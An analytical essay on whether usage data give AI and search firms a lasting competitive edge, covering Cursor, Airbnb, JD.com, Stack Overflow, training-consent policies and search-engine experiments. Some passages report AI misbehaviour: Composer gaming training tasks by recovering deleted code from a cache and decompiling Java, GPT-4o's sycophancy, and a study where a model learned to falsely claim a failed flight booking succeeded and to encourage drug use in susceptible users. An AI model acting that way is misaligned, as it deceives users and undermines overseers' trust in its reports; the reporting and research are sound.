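| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
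| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its starting model on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, but barely beat the score that Moonshot reported for SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor says the results differ because public tests don't resemble real work. The typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and comes with a much shorter and vaguer description. CursorBench may also favour a model trained in the same environment. Still, GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, scored higher on it than Composer 2, presumably without training on Cursor's logs.

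Usage influences this kind of training because it shows the company what to simulate. Cursor chose its practice problems to match the most common uses of the product. It also keeps updating its benchmark as users assign larger tasks, and the typical task in the third version is more than twice the size of that in the first. A company with a deployed product can see early what customers will try next. But a modest sample of sessions is probably enough for this, and Cursor took its benchmark tasks from its own staff.

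According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, the company used 25 times as many artificial tasks for the next version, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. To make one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests show whether it succeeded. A company can make such tasks as hard as it likes, which it can't do with the work customers bring.

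The model also cheated on artificial tasks. Once, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's definition. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Reward gaming is therefore a problem in reinforcement learning generally, not just in training on live users.

Some developers now use the term "data flywheel" for loops that involve no customers. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) uses it for the training of an agent that operates computers through their graphical interfaces. The latest model generates new attempts at tasks, and the developers filter these and use them to train the next model, which generates better ones. Such a loop can speed up automation, but like AlphaProof's loop, it gives no advantage to the firm that deployed first.

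Grok 4.5 is the clearest attempt to use customer interactions at very large scale. Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained it together on data that included trillions of tokens from real sessions between developers and agents. When the model was released in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI claimed it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not those companies' largest and latest. Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

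So a very large amount of usage data helped produce a competitive model, but the model did not beat all its rivals. This is weak evidence for or against a data advantage, because nobody has published results for the same model without the Cursor data. Limited computing power also restricted what Cursor could do with its data. Cursor (2026) named access to a huge fleet of processors as the main benefit when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August. Waymo's driving experiments also suggest that making use of data depends on computing power.

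### Customer support: weaker models gain the most

Airbnb's pilot is a better test of how much usage data add, because the team repeated the training with several models. Zhao and colleagues compared each model with and without the live annotations from support agents, and scored how helpful its replies were.

| Model | Parameters | Without live annotations | With live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
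| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.373 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.379 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.632 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.672 | 0.683 |

The annotations greatly improved the two small models but hardly changed the two large ones. The smallest Llama model with the annotations was about as helpful as the largest without them. A rival with no usage data could therefore have matched that helpfulness by using the largest model, which was also free to download. The annotations still improved the largest model's citation score from 0.105 to 0.122, where 1 means perfect agreement with the sources people chose.

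Usage data can still lower a company's costs when they no longer improve quality much, because the company can use them to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. According to *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, NVIDIA did this with its internal assistant, which serves more than 30,000 employees. It replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that chose which part of the system should handle each question with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model chose correctly 96% of the time and cut the delay by 70%. As in the older models of learning by doing, lower costs can be a worthwhile advantage, but a rival can overcome it by accepting lower profits for a while or waiting for cheaper models.

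Airbnb's results also include the best argument for collecting data during live work. Reviewers checked whether annotations were consistent with what agents had told customers. For judgments about which documents were relevant, the consistency score was 0.923 when agents annotated their own live cases and 0.436 under the older offline procedure. For preferences between two draft replies, the scores were 0.832 and 0.635.

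In a separate experiment with about 2,000 cases, some agents annotated during the conversation and others afterwards. Reports of missing knowledge were consistent 76.5% of the time when agents made them during the conversation, but only 63.9% when they made them afterwards. The delay made no real difference to the other annotations. An agent who has just learned an unwritten rule about refunds may forget to mention it an hour later. A company that buys old support logs would struggle to recover this information, because it was never in the logs.

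However, annotating a case took agents almost six minutes, based on the median time for each of the four steps. That is about an hour a day for an agent who annotated eleven cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents could tire of the extra work over a longer period.

### A fraud system that has to keep learning

Fraud review is harder for a data flywheel because fraudsters change their methods. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, in which a language model analyses suspicious orders and human experts accept or correct its analysis.

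General models made mistakes because they lacked local knowledge. When 20 orders from one restaurant came from the same internet address, a general model treated this as proof of a bot attack. JD.com's experts knew that people in the same office building or on the same campus often order together. The company therefore built a knowledge base of 1,850 entries from its documents, code and meeting notes, which 15 senior experts helped check. Experts can add an entry as soon as they notice a new type of fraud. Their corrections also become training examples when the company updates the model.

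JD.com randomly sent 80% of cases to the new system and 20% to the old one. Average review time fell from 15.2 minutes to 3.1, and cases reviewed each day rose from 945 to 4,600. Experts accepted 82% of the new system's analyses, compared with 31% of the old system's standard explanations.

This A/B test shows that the new system was very useful, but it doesn't show that the flywheel was useful, because the old system differed in almost every respect. In offline tests, the language model was no better than the old system at spotting fraud overall, because it found slightly more of the fraudulent cases (84% compared with 82%) but also flagged more of the harmless ones (10% compared with 4%). Its main advantage was giving reasons that an expert could check quickly.

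The evidence about the flywheel itself comes from a 90-day record. Lu and colleagues tracked the seven-day rolling average of the share of analyses that experts accepted, and retrained the model whenever this average fell 5% below its last stable level. Acceptance fell and recovered twice, settling at 86% after the first recovery and peaking at 87% after the second.

A 5% fall from 86% left acceptance at about 82%. The second round of training raised it by roughly five points, about four of which only restored the earlier level. Without retraining, the system would probably have kept getting worse, so the loop was valuable, but it seemed to maintain performance more than to produce accelerating gains.

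Lu and colleagues also treat the gradual rise in acceptance over about seven days after an update as a sign of progressive improvement, but a seven-day average would show the same slope after a sudden jump. They report no group of cases that stayed with the old model during the 90 days, so some of the recovery could have other causes, such as a change in the mix of cases or experts getting used to the system's style.

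The trial also suggests how much automation speeds up learning. Experts reviewed almost five times as many cases with the new system, but they rejected only 18% of its analyses, or about 830 a day, compared with about 650 a day under the old system. At 87% acceptance, the same workload would produce about 600 rejections a day. If the model learns most from corrections, the nearly fivefold increase in reviewed cases brought little or no increase in the most informative data. The illustrative growth model predicts the slowest progress under these conditions.

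### Could a rival gather enough?

Most of these trials used little data. The table gives rough estimates of how long a newcomer would need to collect as much. The estimate for Tencent's method is based on an assumed yield of one usable example per hundred requests.

| System | Data behind the reported result | Time for a newcomer to collect as much |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's code completion | 50,000 selected examples | 18 days with 1,000 developers |
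| Airbnb's support assistant | About 5,000 annotated cases | 11 working days with 40 agents |
| JD.com's fraud review | 5,000 cases for the initial training | A month with a similar flow of cases |
| Cursor's live training | Billions of tokens for each update | Up to 2 days per update with a tenth of Cursor's usage |

A newcomer would also need time to build the pipeline, and its first product has to be good enough for people to use. Tencent's baseline suggests that the product need not be very good, since developers were using the assistant every day while rejecting three quarters of its suggestions. A large company can start with its own employees, as Tencent did.

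Rivals would still be unable to get some of the data. Nobody outside JD.com, for example, can collect its fraud cases. But a rival serving a different company needs that company's cases, since Airbnb's refund policies are of little use to an airline. An earlier supplier of support software has those cases only if it served the same company, so its advantage comes mainly from within-user learning.

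Cursor's live training offers the leader the most protection, because a rival needs active users and cannot substitute archived data or a few weeks of annotation. A rival with a tenth of the usage could still update its model several times a week. How far behind the slower updates would leave it depends on how much each one improves the model, which Cursor has not published.

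## How the loop breaks: bad signals, missing data and withheld consent

A large base of active users protects a leader only if their use makes the product better, and sometimes it makes the product worse.

### When users reward the wrong behaviour

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The company responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

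OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses why an update made its chat model more sycophantic. The company trains its chat models by scoring their answers on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

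The ratings were therefore one of several possible causes. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and reports no test that removed only the ratings. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

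I find the failure at the release stage more worrying than the one in training. OpenAI had run an A/B test, which is normally good evidence, and the users who tried the new model liked it. But these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a poor check on the training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to support their concern and relied on the A/B results. It has since promised to block releases on such qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good.

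Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated the danger in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small open model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

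In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The model learned to encourage the users who would reward encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of the total. It identified them from hints about their personalities and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The problem is therefore easy to miss. At that 2% rate, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

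The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped somewhat more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how much bad behaviour real customers would cause. Similar but milder problems have since appeared in live products. GPT-4o became too agreeable, and Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Neither company reported anything like the targeted lying in the experiment, and both corrected the problem once they noticed it. A firm can learn from ratings if it also has an independent check on them. In the flight example, it could look up whether the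 booking exists.

### Options the system never tries

Even accurate feedback covers only the actions the system took. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees the payout only from the machine they played.

Suppose a support bot handles 1,000 cases a week and never escalates one to a human agent. It resolves most questions about late parcels but few refund disputes. The last two columns of the table describe two companies where the bot performs identically but the human agents have different powers.

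| Type of case | Cases per week | Bot solves | Agents would solve, if they can make exceptions | Agents would solve, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 700 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Disputed refunds | 300 | 60 | 240 | 60 |

Escalating the refund disputes would solve 180 more cases a week at the first company, but at the second it would solve none and waste the agents' time. The bot's records look the same at both. After a year, either company would have 52,000 records and a precise estimate of the bot's 20% success rate on refunds, but no evidence about whether to escalate.

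Twenty escalated disputes would probably be enough to distinguish the two companies, since agents would solve about 16 of them at the first and about four at the second. The company should choose these cases at random, because if only the angriest customers reach a human, the results may not apply to the rest. The bot could also learn by imitating how the agents handled the cases.

A trial that is too small can do lasting damage. Suppose the first company tries escalating five disputes and will continue only if agents solve at least half of them. There is about a 6% chance that they solve two or fewer, in which case the company stops escalating and never gathers the evidence that would correct its mistake. If the second company's agents get lucky with their first five cases, the company keeps escalating and soon discovers its mistake because most attempts fail. A system that learns only from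 its own choices therefore tends to stay too pessimistic about options it tried briefly and dropped.

Language models sometimes experiment by accident, because they choose their words partly at random. This is how the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues stumbled on lying. But random wording won't help a bot whose software gives it no way to escalate. Cursor had a similar problem when Composer asked users questions instead of making edits, because there was no record of whether the avoided edits would have worked.

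For common decisions, this gives a first mover little advantage, because a small firm can spare 20 cases too. But if a choice comes up once in 100,000 cases, 20 trials require two million cases. A leader with that much traffic can learn something its rivals can't, but only if it runs the trials.

### When people stop answering in public

Developers also depend on data that people produce outside their products, and a successful product can lead people to stop producing it. Coding models learned a good deal from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions and vote on the answers.

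Posting on Stack Overflow fell soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was a less viable substitute, and attributed a 15.6% drop in posting to ChatGPT. In a simple before-and-after count in *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), answers fell by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391, and questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%.

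The decline has since grown much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages and found that, three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. The 2023 comparison isolates ChatGPT's effect better because it uses other sites as a control. The trend might have changed for other reasons over three years, although they would have to be major to explain a fall this large.

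Easy questions disappeared fastest. Among questions about Python, the share that Han and colleagues classed as basic fell from 33.5% to 6.7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%. Popular topics lost share to obscure ones, and the languages with the most existing questions tended to decline most. One would expect this pattern if people took their questions to models that had learned from the old answers.

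Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If Python questions fell by the same 80%, about 20 are now asked for every 100 before. On this rough calculation, advanced questions fell from 15 to 11, or by about a quarter, and basic ones fell from 33 to one.

Programmers still need help, but they now ask an assistant, whose maker may record the exchange. Tencent's developers trigger more code-completion requests in a day than all the questions Han and colleagues counted over five years.

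These records are only a partial substitute. A Stack Overflow thread contains answers, often from people who had solved the problem themselves, and votes on which was best, while a chat log contains the question and the model's reply. If the reply is wrong and the programmer finds the solution elsewhere, the log contains the failed reply but not the solution. Coding assistants record corrections, but seldom the reasons for them. The missing information hardly matters for basic questions, which models can already answer, but it matters more for hard problems and for new software that nobody has written about yet.

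*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) states flatly that no log of conversations with language models can replicate the site's archive. But the claim is about research into how developers combine languages, so it is weak evidence about training.

The clearest change is in access, since any developer could train on Stack Overflow's public archive, but only the firm that runs an assistant has its logs. A newcomer can still use the old answers, which will remain useful for a long time if they age as slowly as Reddit's technology posts. But it will find fewer public answers about tools released from now on, and the firms with many users today will have the best record of how people struggle with those tools. Nobody has measured how much that record is worth, and it helps a firm only if its users let it train on what they do.

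### What firms may train on

Most leading firms now train on individuals' data unless the user objects, but train on business customers' data only if the customer agrees. Anthropic adopted this arrangement with its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) is more critical, saying that Anthropic previously trained on users' conversations only if they had turned the setting on, and now may do so unless they turn it off.

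OpenAI still trains on individuals' conversations by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Microsoft's GitHub adopted the same default for its coding assistant, Copilot, in April 2026. Whether Cursor trains on users' data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| Product | Individual accounts | Business accounts | Date of terms |
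|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Training unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in or sends feedback | August 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Training unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in | March 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Training unless the user opts out | No training | April 2026 |
| Cursor | Training if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode on by default for teams | June 2026 |

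Anthropic's policy change covers only new or resumed chats and coding sessions, so the company did not gain the right to train on all its users' old conversations. It keeps data for up to five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise. The years of use before it asked for consent therefore left it with much less training data than they would suggest.

An early product didn't automatically give GitHub a working flywheel either. Copilot had been on general sale since 2022, but GitHub says that it built its initial models from public data and hand-crafted examples, and that it started adding Microsoft employees' interactions in the year before the change.

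Private repositories can also be less private than users expect. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises not to train on their stored contents. But if someone on an individual plan uses Copilot in one, GitHub may train on the prompts and snippets from that session.

Cursor's rules became harder to follow after SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it. In October, The Information published *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. An investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX, but customers who hear about one may well turn on Privacy Mode.

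### How much use lies outside the loop

Suppose that business accounts make up a share b of valuable use, measured by what customers pay, and that individuals who opt out account for a share p of the rest. If few businesses opt in, the share of use that the firm can't train on is

b + (1 − b)p.

Companies publish very little about either number, so the following values are guesses.

| Business share, b | Opted-out share of individual use, p | Use outside the loop |
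|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 79% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |

About three quarters of professional use is probably outside the loop. The share would be much lower for casual chat, which comes mostly from individuals. Cursor said in 2025 that half its users had Privacy Mode on (Willison, 2025), and company administrators can stop staff from turning it off (Cursor, *Privacy and data*). If users with Privacy Mode on each did twice as much work as the others, two thirds of Cursor's use was outside the loop.

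The missing business data also differs from the data individuals provide. Large companies have old, sprawling codebases and unwritten rules that a student's project lacks, so a firm could keep collecting data from individuals and still learn little about the work businesses pay most to automate. The data businesses do share can also be skewed. Anthropic may train on material that commercial customers send with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same kind of signal that OpenAI suspects played a part in the GPT-4o case.

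To fill the gap, OpenAI offers some organisations free use of its models in return for their data. The most generous offer is a million tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs this way, so the offer excludes some of the most valuable work.

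A firm can also learn from its customers without training on their data. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, argues that this is the real danger, and that AI companies are absorbing their customers' know-how. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software and so has an interest in alarming people, but the essay cites an OpenAI study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title. OpenAI could use such a study to decide which kinds of work to simulate in training, much as Cursor chose its practice problems to match common uses. Such summaries wouldn't show how an expert fixed a particular bad answer, so they are a much weaker substitute for the data than Chavez implies.

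Chavez's most dramatic example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI announced it had solved in September 2026, a day after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's tools, posted results on it. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from this use had helped improve its models, then said an internal review had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. OpenAI says it set about 10,000 agents to work on the problem because it had heard rumours of a breakthrough. If so, the episode shows that a tip can be valuable, and a company can get one without any usage data.

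The simplest way around the consent problem is for a company to train on its own employees' data. GitHub says that training on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it plans to add its own employees' data. Where what a model learns this way also applies in other workplaces, as it did at Tencent, big employers have the advantage whether or not they deployed first.

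## Search engines and online retail: natural and field experiments

Web search is the longest-running and best-measured product that learns from its users. For more than twenty years, search engines have recorded what people typed, what results they were shown and what they clicked in each search. Regulators or researchers have also several times changed how much data a search engine had while its algorithm stayed the same, which rarely happens with coding assistants or support bots.

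Most of these studies measure quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which people click a result (in some studies, only the top result). The measure is convenient but rough, because someone who finds the answer on the results page doesn't need to click.

### When search engines kept less data

In April 2008 a data-protection group advising the European Commission urged search engines to keep their logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to three that December, and Microsoft's Bing went from 18 months to six in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They tracked where British users went after leaving each search engine, using engines that had not changed their policies as the comparison. If results had become worse, more people should have gone on to a search site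 to try again.

They found no such increase. The average search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine, and over two months the cuts changed that share by −0.01 percentage points at Yahoo and −0.05 at Bing, neither distinguishable from zero. Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months in 2011, also with no visible effect. The Bing estimate is fairly precise, but the margin of error at Yahoo is wide enough that repeat searches could have risen by about a quarter.

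The larger problem is that the policies mainly anonymised the logs, for example by deleting the IP address that links one person's searches together. Bing could presumably still count which results people chose after typing "cheap flights to Lisbon". The study therefore tests the value of old personal histories better than the value of click counts. It also misses users who accept a mediocre result. Chiou and Tucker suggest that old data may help little with current news, which fits the short half-lives of Reddit's news posts.

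### What another thousand clicks buy

Popular queries get more clicks partly because they are easy. Nearly everyone who types "facebook" wants the same site, so a simple comparison of popular and rare queries exaggerates the value of data. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) avoided this bias by following the same queries over time on two large search engines. The study used about 18,000 queries that began the year rare and became moderately popular.

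The click-through rate rose by about two percentage points over the first thousand clicks, from roughly 67% on one search engine and 71% on the other. The overall gap between rare and popular queries was around 20 points, so most of it probably came from differences in query difficulty. On the search engine where researchers could check, about 98% of clicks went to pages the engine had already found, so the improvement came from ranking old pages better rather than finding new ones.

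Two percentage points may matter more than they seem to. He et al., most of whom worked at Microsoft, assume for illustration that a newcomer with no usage data would reach 60%, compared with 70% for the established firms. Two or three points would then be 20 to 30% of the 10-point range in which the firms compete.

Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, also found that Yahoo's results for a search term improved as more people searched for it. Their *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023) found that Yahoo learned more efficiently from searches across users when it had more data on each of them. A simple count of searches would therefore understate the advantage of a firm with extensive data on each user.

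This is hard to reconcile with Chiou and Tucker, because Yahoo's 2008 policy made it harder to link a person's searches. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measure different things. Learning could slow slightly without noticeably more people going to another search site within six months.

### The value of data on rare queries

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2020 experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries with the same algorithm and index of web pages, changing only the amount of click data it used. It tested twelve amounts, from 0.1% of the click data it had to all of it. Nearly 600 people then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

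| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week in the sample | Share of traffic | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

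Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's on popular queries but much worse on rare ones, where Google's ratings fell only slightly. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic. Whether a query is rare also depends on the firm's size, since a query that Cliqz's users type once a week may reach Google thousands of times.

Klein and colleagues call their estimates conservative because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. But the way they shrank the data biases the estimates in the opposite direction. They multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down, so a result with a single recorded click disappeared even at 90%. A random 10% cut would have kept nine out of ten such clicks. Single clicks are presumably most common on rare queries, so the curve for those queries is probably too steep near its upper end. This doesn't affect the gap between Cliqz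 and Google, but the experiment can't show whether more data would have closed it.

Cliqz announced its closure soon afterwards. Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search, but probably not sufficient. The experiment shows that data help, which is a weaker claim than that they are necessary. (One of the team, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the model in which data-driven markets tip to a single firm.)

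A follower can sometimes use what a leader has learned without getting its data. In an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen (*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*), a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions for some of its users. According to Klein and colleagues, the click-through rate on the smaller engine's suggestions fell by 4.6%.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

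Online retailers learn from purchases in much the same way. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) found that Amazon's demand forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, with diminishing returns. Adding products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Forecasts also improved over time in ways that neither kind of data explained, and Bajari and colleagues attribute this to better models and technology.

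Results from Amazon's forecasting systems suggest that a shop that has sold umbrellas for five years can forecast umbrella sales better than one that started last year, but gains little from having sold raincoats as well. This weakens the case for self-acceleration, which needs data from one task to help with others. A first mover has some protection on established products, but every retailer starts without a sales history when a new product appears. A model designed to share information between products might gain more from a wide product range than Amazon's systems did at the time.

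### Paying people to leave Google

A flywheel also needs better results to attract more users. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American desktop users in spring 2024. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people stayed to the end. At the start, 96% of them used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these Google users to different offers.

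| Offer to Google users | Bing's share of their searches during the offer | Bing's share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 1% |
| Choose a default search engine, with help changing the setting | n/a | 2.5% |
| $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 31%, 64% or 74% | 22% |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, then no reminder | 73% | 40% |

Almost nobody left Google when asked to choose a search engine, so the effort of changing a setting explains little of its market share. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of those who switched to Bing for $10, a third kept it when they next had a free choice. When researchers later asked people in the two-week groups why they had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

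More people stayed with Bing after the two-day offer, but partly out of inertia. When asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, while 38% said they preferred Bing. The team estimates that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine. Bing users learned little from two weeks with Google, which suggests that they already knew how good Google was.

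In a test of search quality, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for half of the Google users who had accepted $10. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, from about 24%, and people gave Bing lower ratings. Bing's later market share fell by only 3.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the true fall could be as large as nine points.

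This weak response may also explain why global market shares had barely moved by September 2024, after Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023. Klein and colleagues take the small change as a sign that data matter more than algorithms. But if most people never try Bing, they won't notice an improvement from either source.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much Bing learns from its own users. They took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared on Bing for a year and tracked them over the following year. People who search for a news story early may be more inclined to click than people who search for it later, so the team counted only the improvements that came from changes in the top result.

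The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. By this estimate, doubling Bing's data would add about 0.6 percentage points to its average rate of 23.5%, and access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate to 24.8%.

Reversing the results lowered Bing's clicks by 15 points and its market share by 3.4 points. If the effect is proportional, a 1.3-point gain in clicks would raise market share by only about 0.3 points, or 0.8 at the upper end of the margin of error. This rough estimate applies only to people who have tried Bing.

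The team's full model gives a similar answer. It covers only Google and Bing on American desktops.

| Scenario | Google's market share | Benefit to consumers, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | n/a |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
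| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Everyone is attentive, well informed and free to switch | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | $5.94 |

The model also includes the flywheel, which adds only about 1% to a policy's effect on market share. If a new policy directly raised Bing's share by ten percentage points, the flywheel would add about another tenth of a point.

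Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It relies on strong assumptions and on queries that were new to Bing, and it leaves out any extra investment that a more competitive market might bring. Their volunteers were survey takers on desktop computers, where switching may be easier than on phones. One member of the team has advised Google in litigation, three used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs.

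Bing also has far more data than a newcomer. In the ratings that Klein and colleagues collected, Bing was much better than Cliqz on rare queries. Google's data could therefore greatly improve a small search engine while adding little to Bing, so the two studies are compatible.

### The court's view of scale

In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The case centred on the roughly $26 billion a year that Google pays to be the default search engine on browsers and phones.

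The court gave data a much larger role than Allcott and colleagues do. It found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million distinct queries compared on Google and Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing. The court concluded that Google had denied its rivals the queries they needed to improve by securing the defaults.

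Counting distinct queries exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people phrase the same request in many ways. He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by what people wanted and found about a tenth as many separate requests. A search engine that recognises similar queries can learn about one it has never seen.

Both the court's findings and the experiment suggest that default settings protect Google, but for different reasons. According to the court, defaults bring in data that keep Google's results better, whereas in the experiment they mainly stop people from learning what Bing is like. Both explanations could be partly right, because the court was judging the effect of many years of contracts on every rival, while the experiment estimates what Bing would gain from data now.

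However, one piece of the court's evidence counts against a strong flywheel. As Allcott and colleagues note, the court cited internal Google experiments suggesting that the company would lose little revenue if its results were much worse. This is a sign of market power, and it also suggests that a rival would gain few users by moderately improving its quality.

### Orders to share search data

In September 2025 the court banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data. It let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the government asked the appeals court in July 2026 to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with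 Apple and others. If Allcott and colleagues are right, those payments affect market share far more than the data do.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further on data by requiring Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that hardly anyone bought the dataset. The data were on average four and a half months old. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed more than 90% of distinct queries.

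The filter therefore removed the data that the Cliqz experiment found most useful and kept the queries that a small search engine can already handle. The lack of buyers fits that finding, although the delay and the licence terms may also have discouraged potential buyers.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what anonymized search data Google must share with rivals. They will get daily records, more precise locations and up to five years of access, at a price based on what sharing costs Google. The order also covers AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*).

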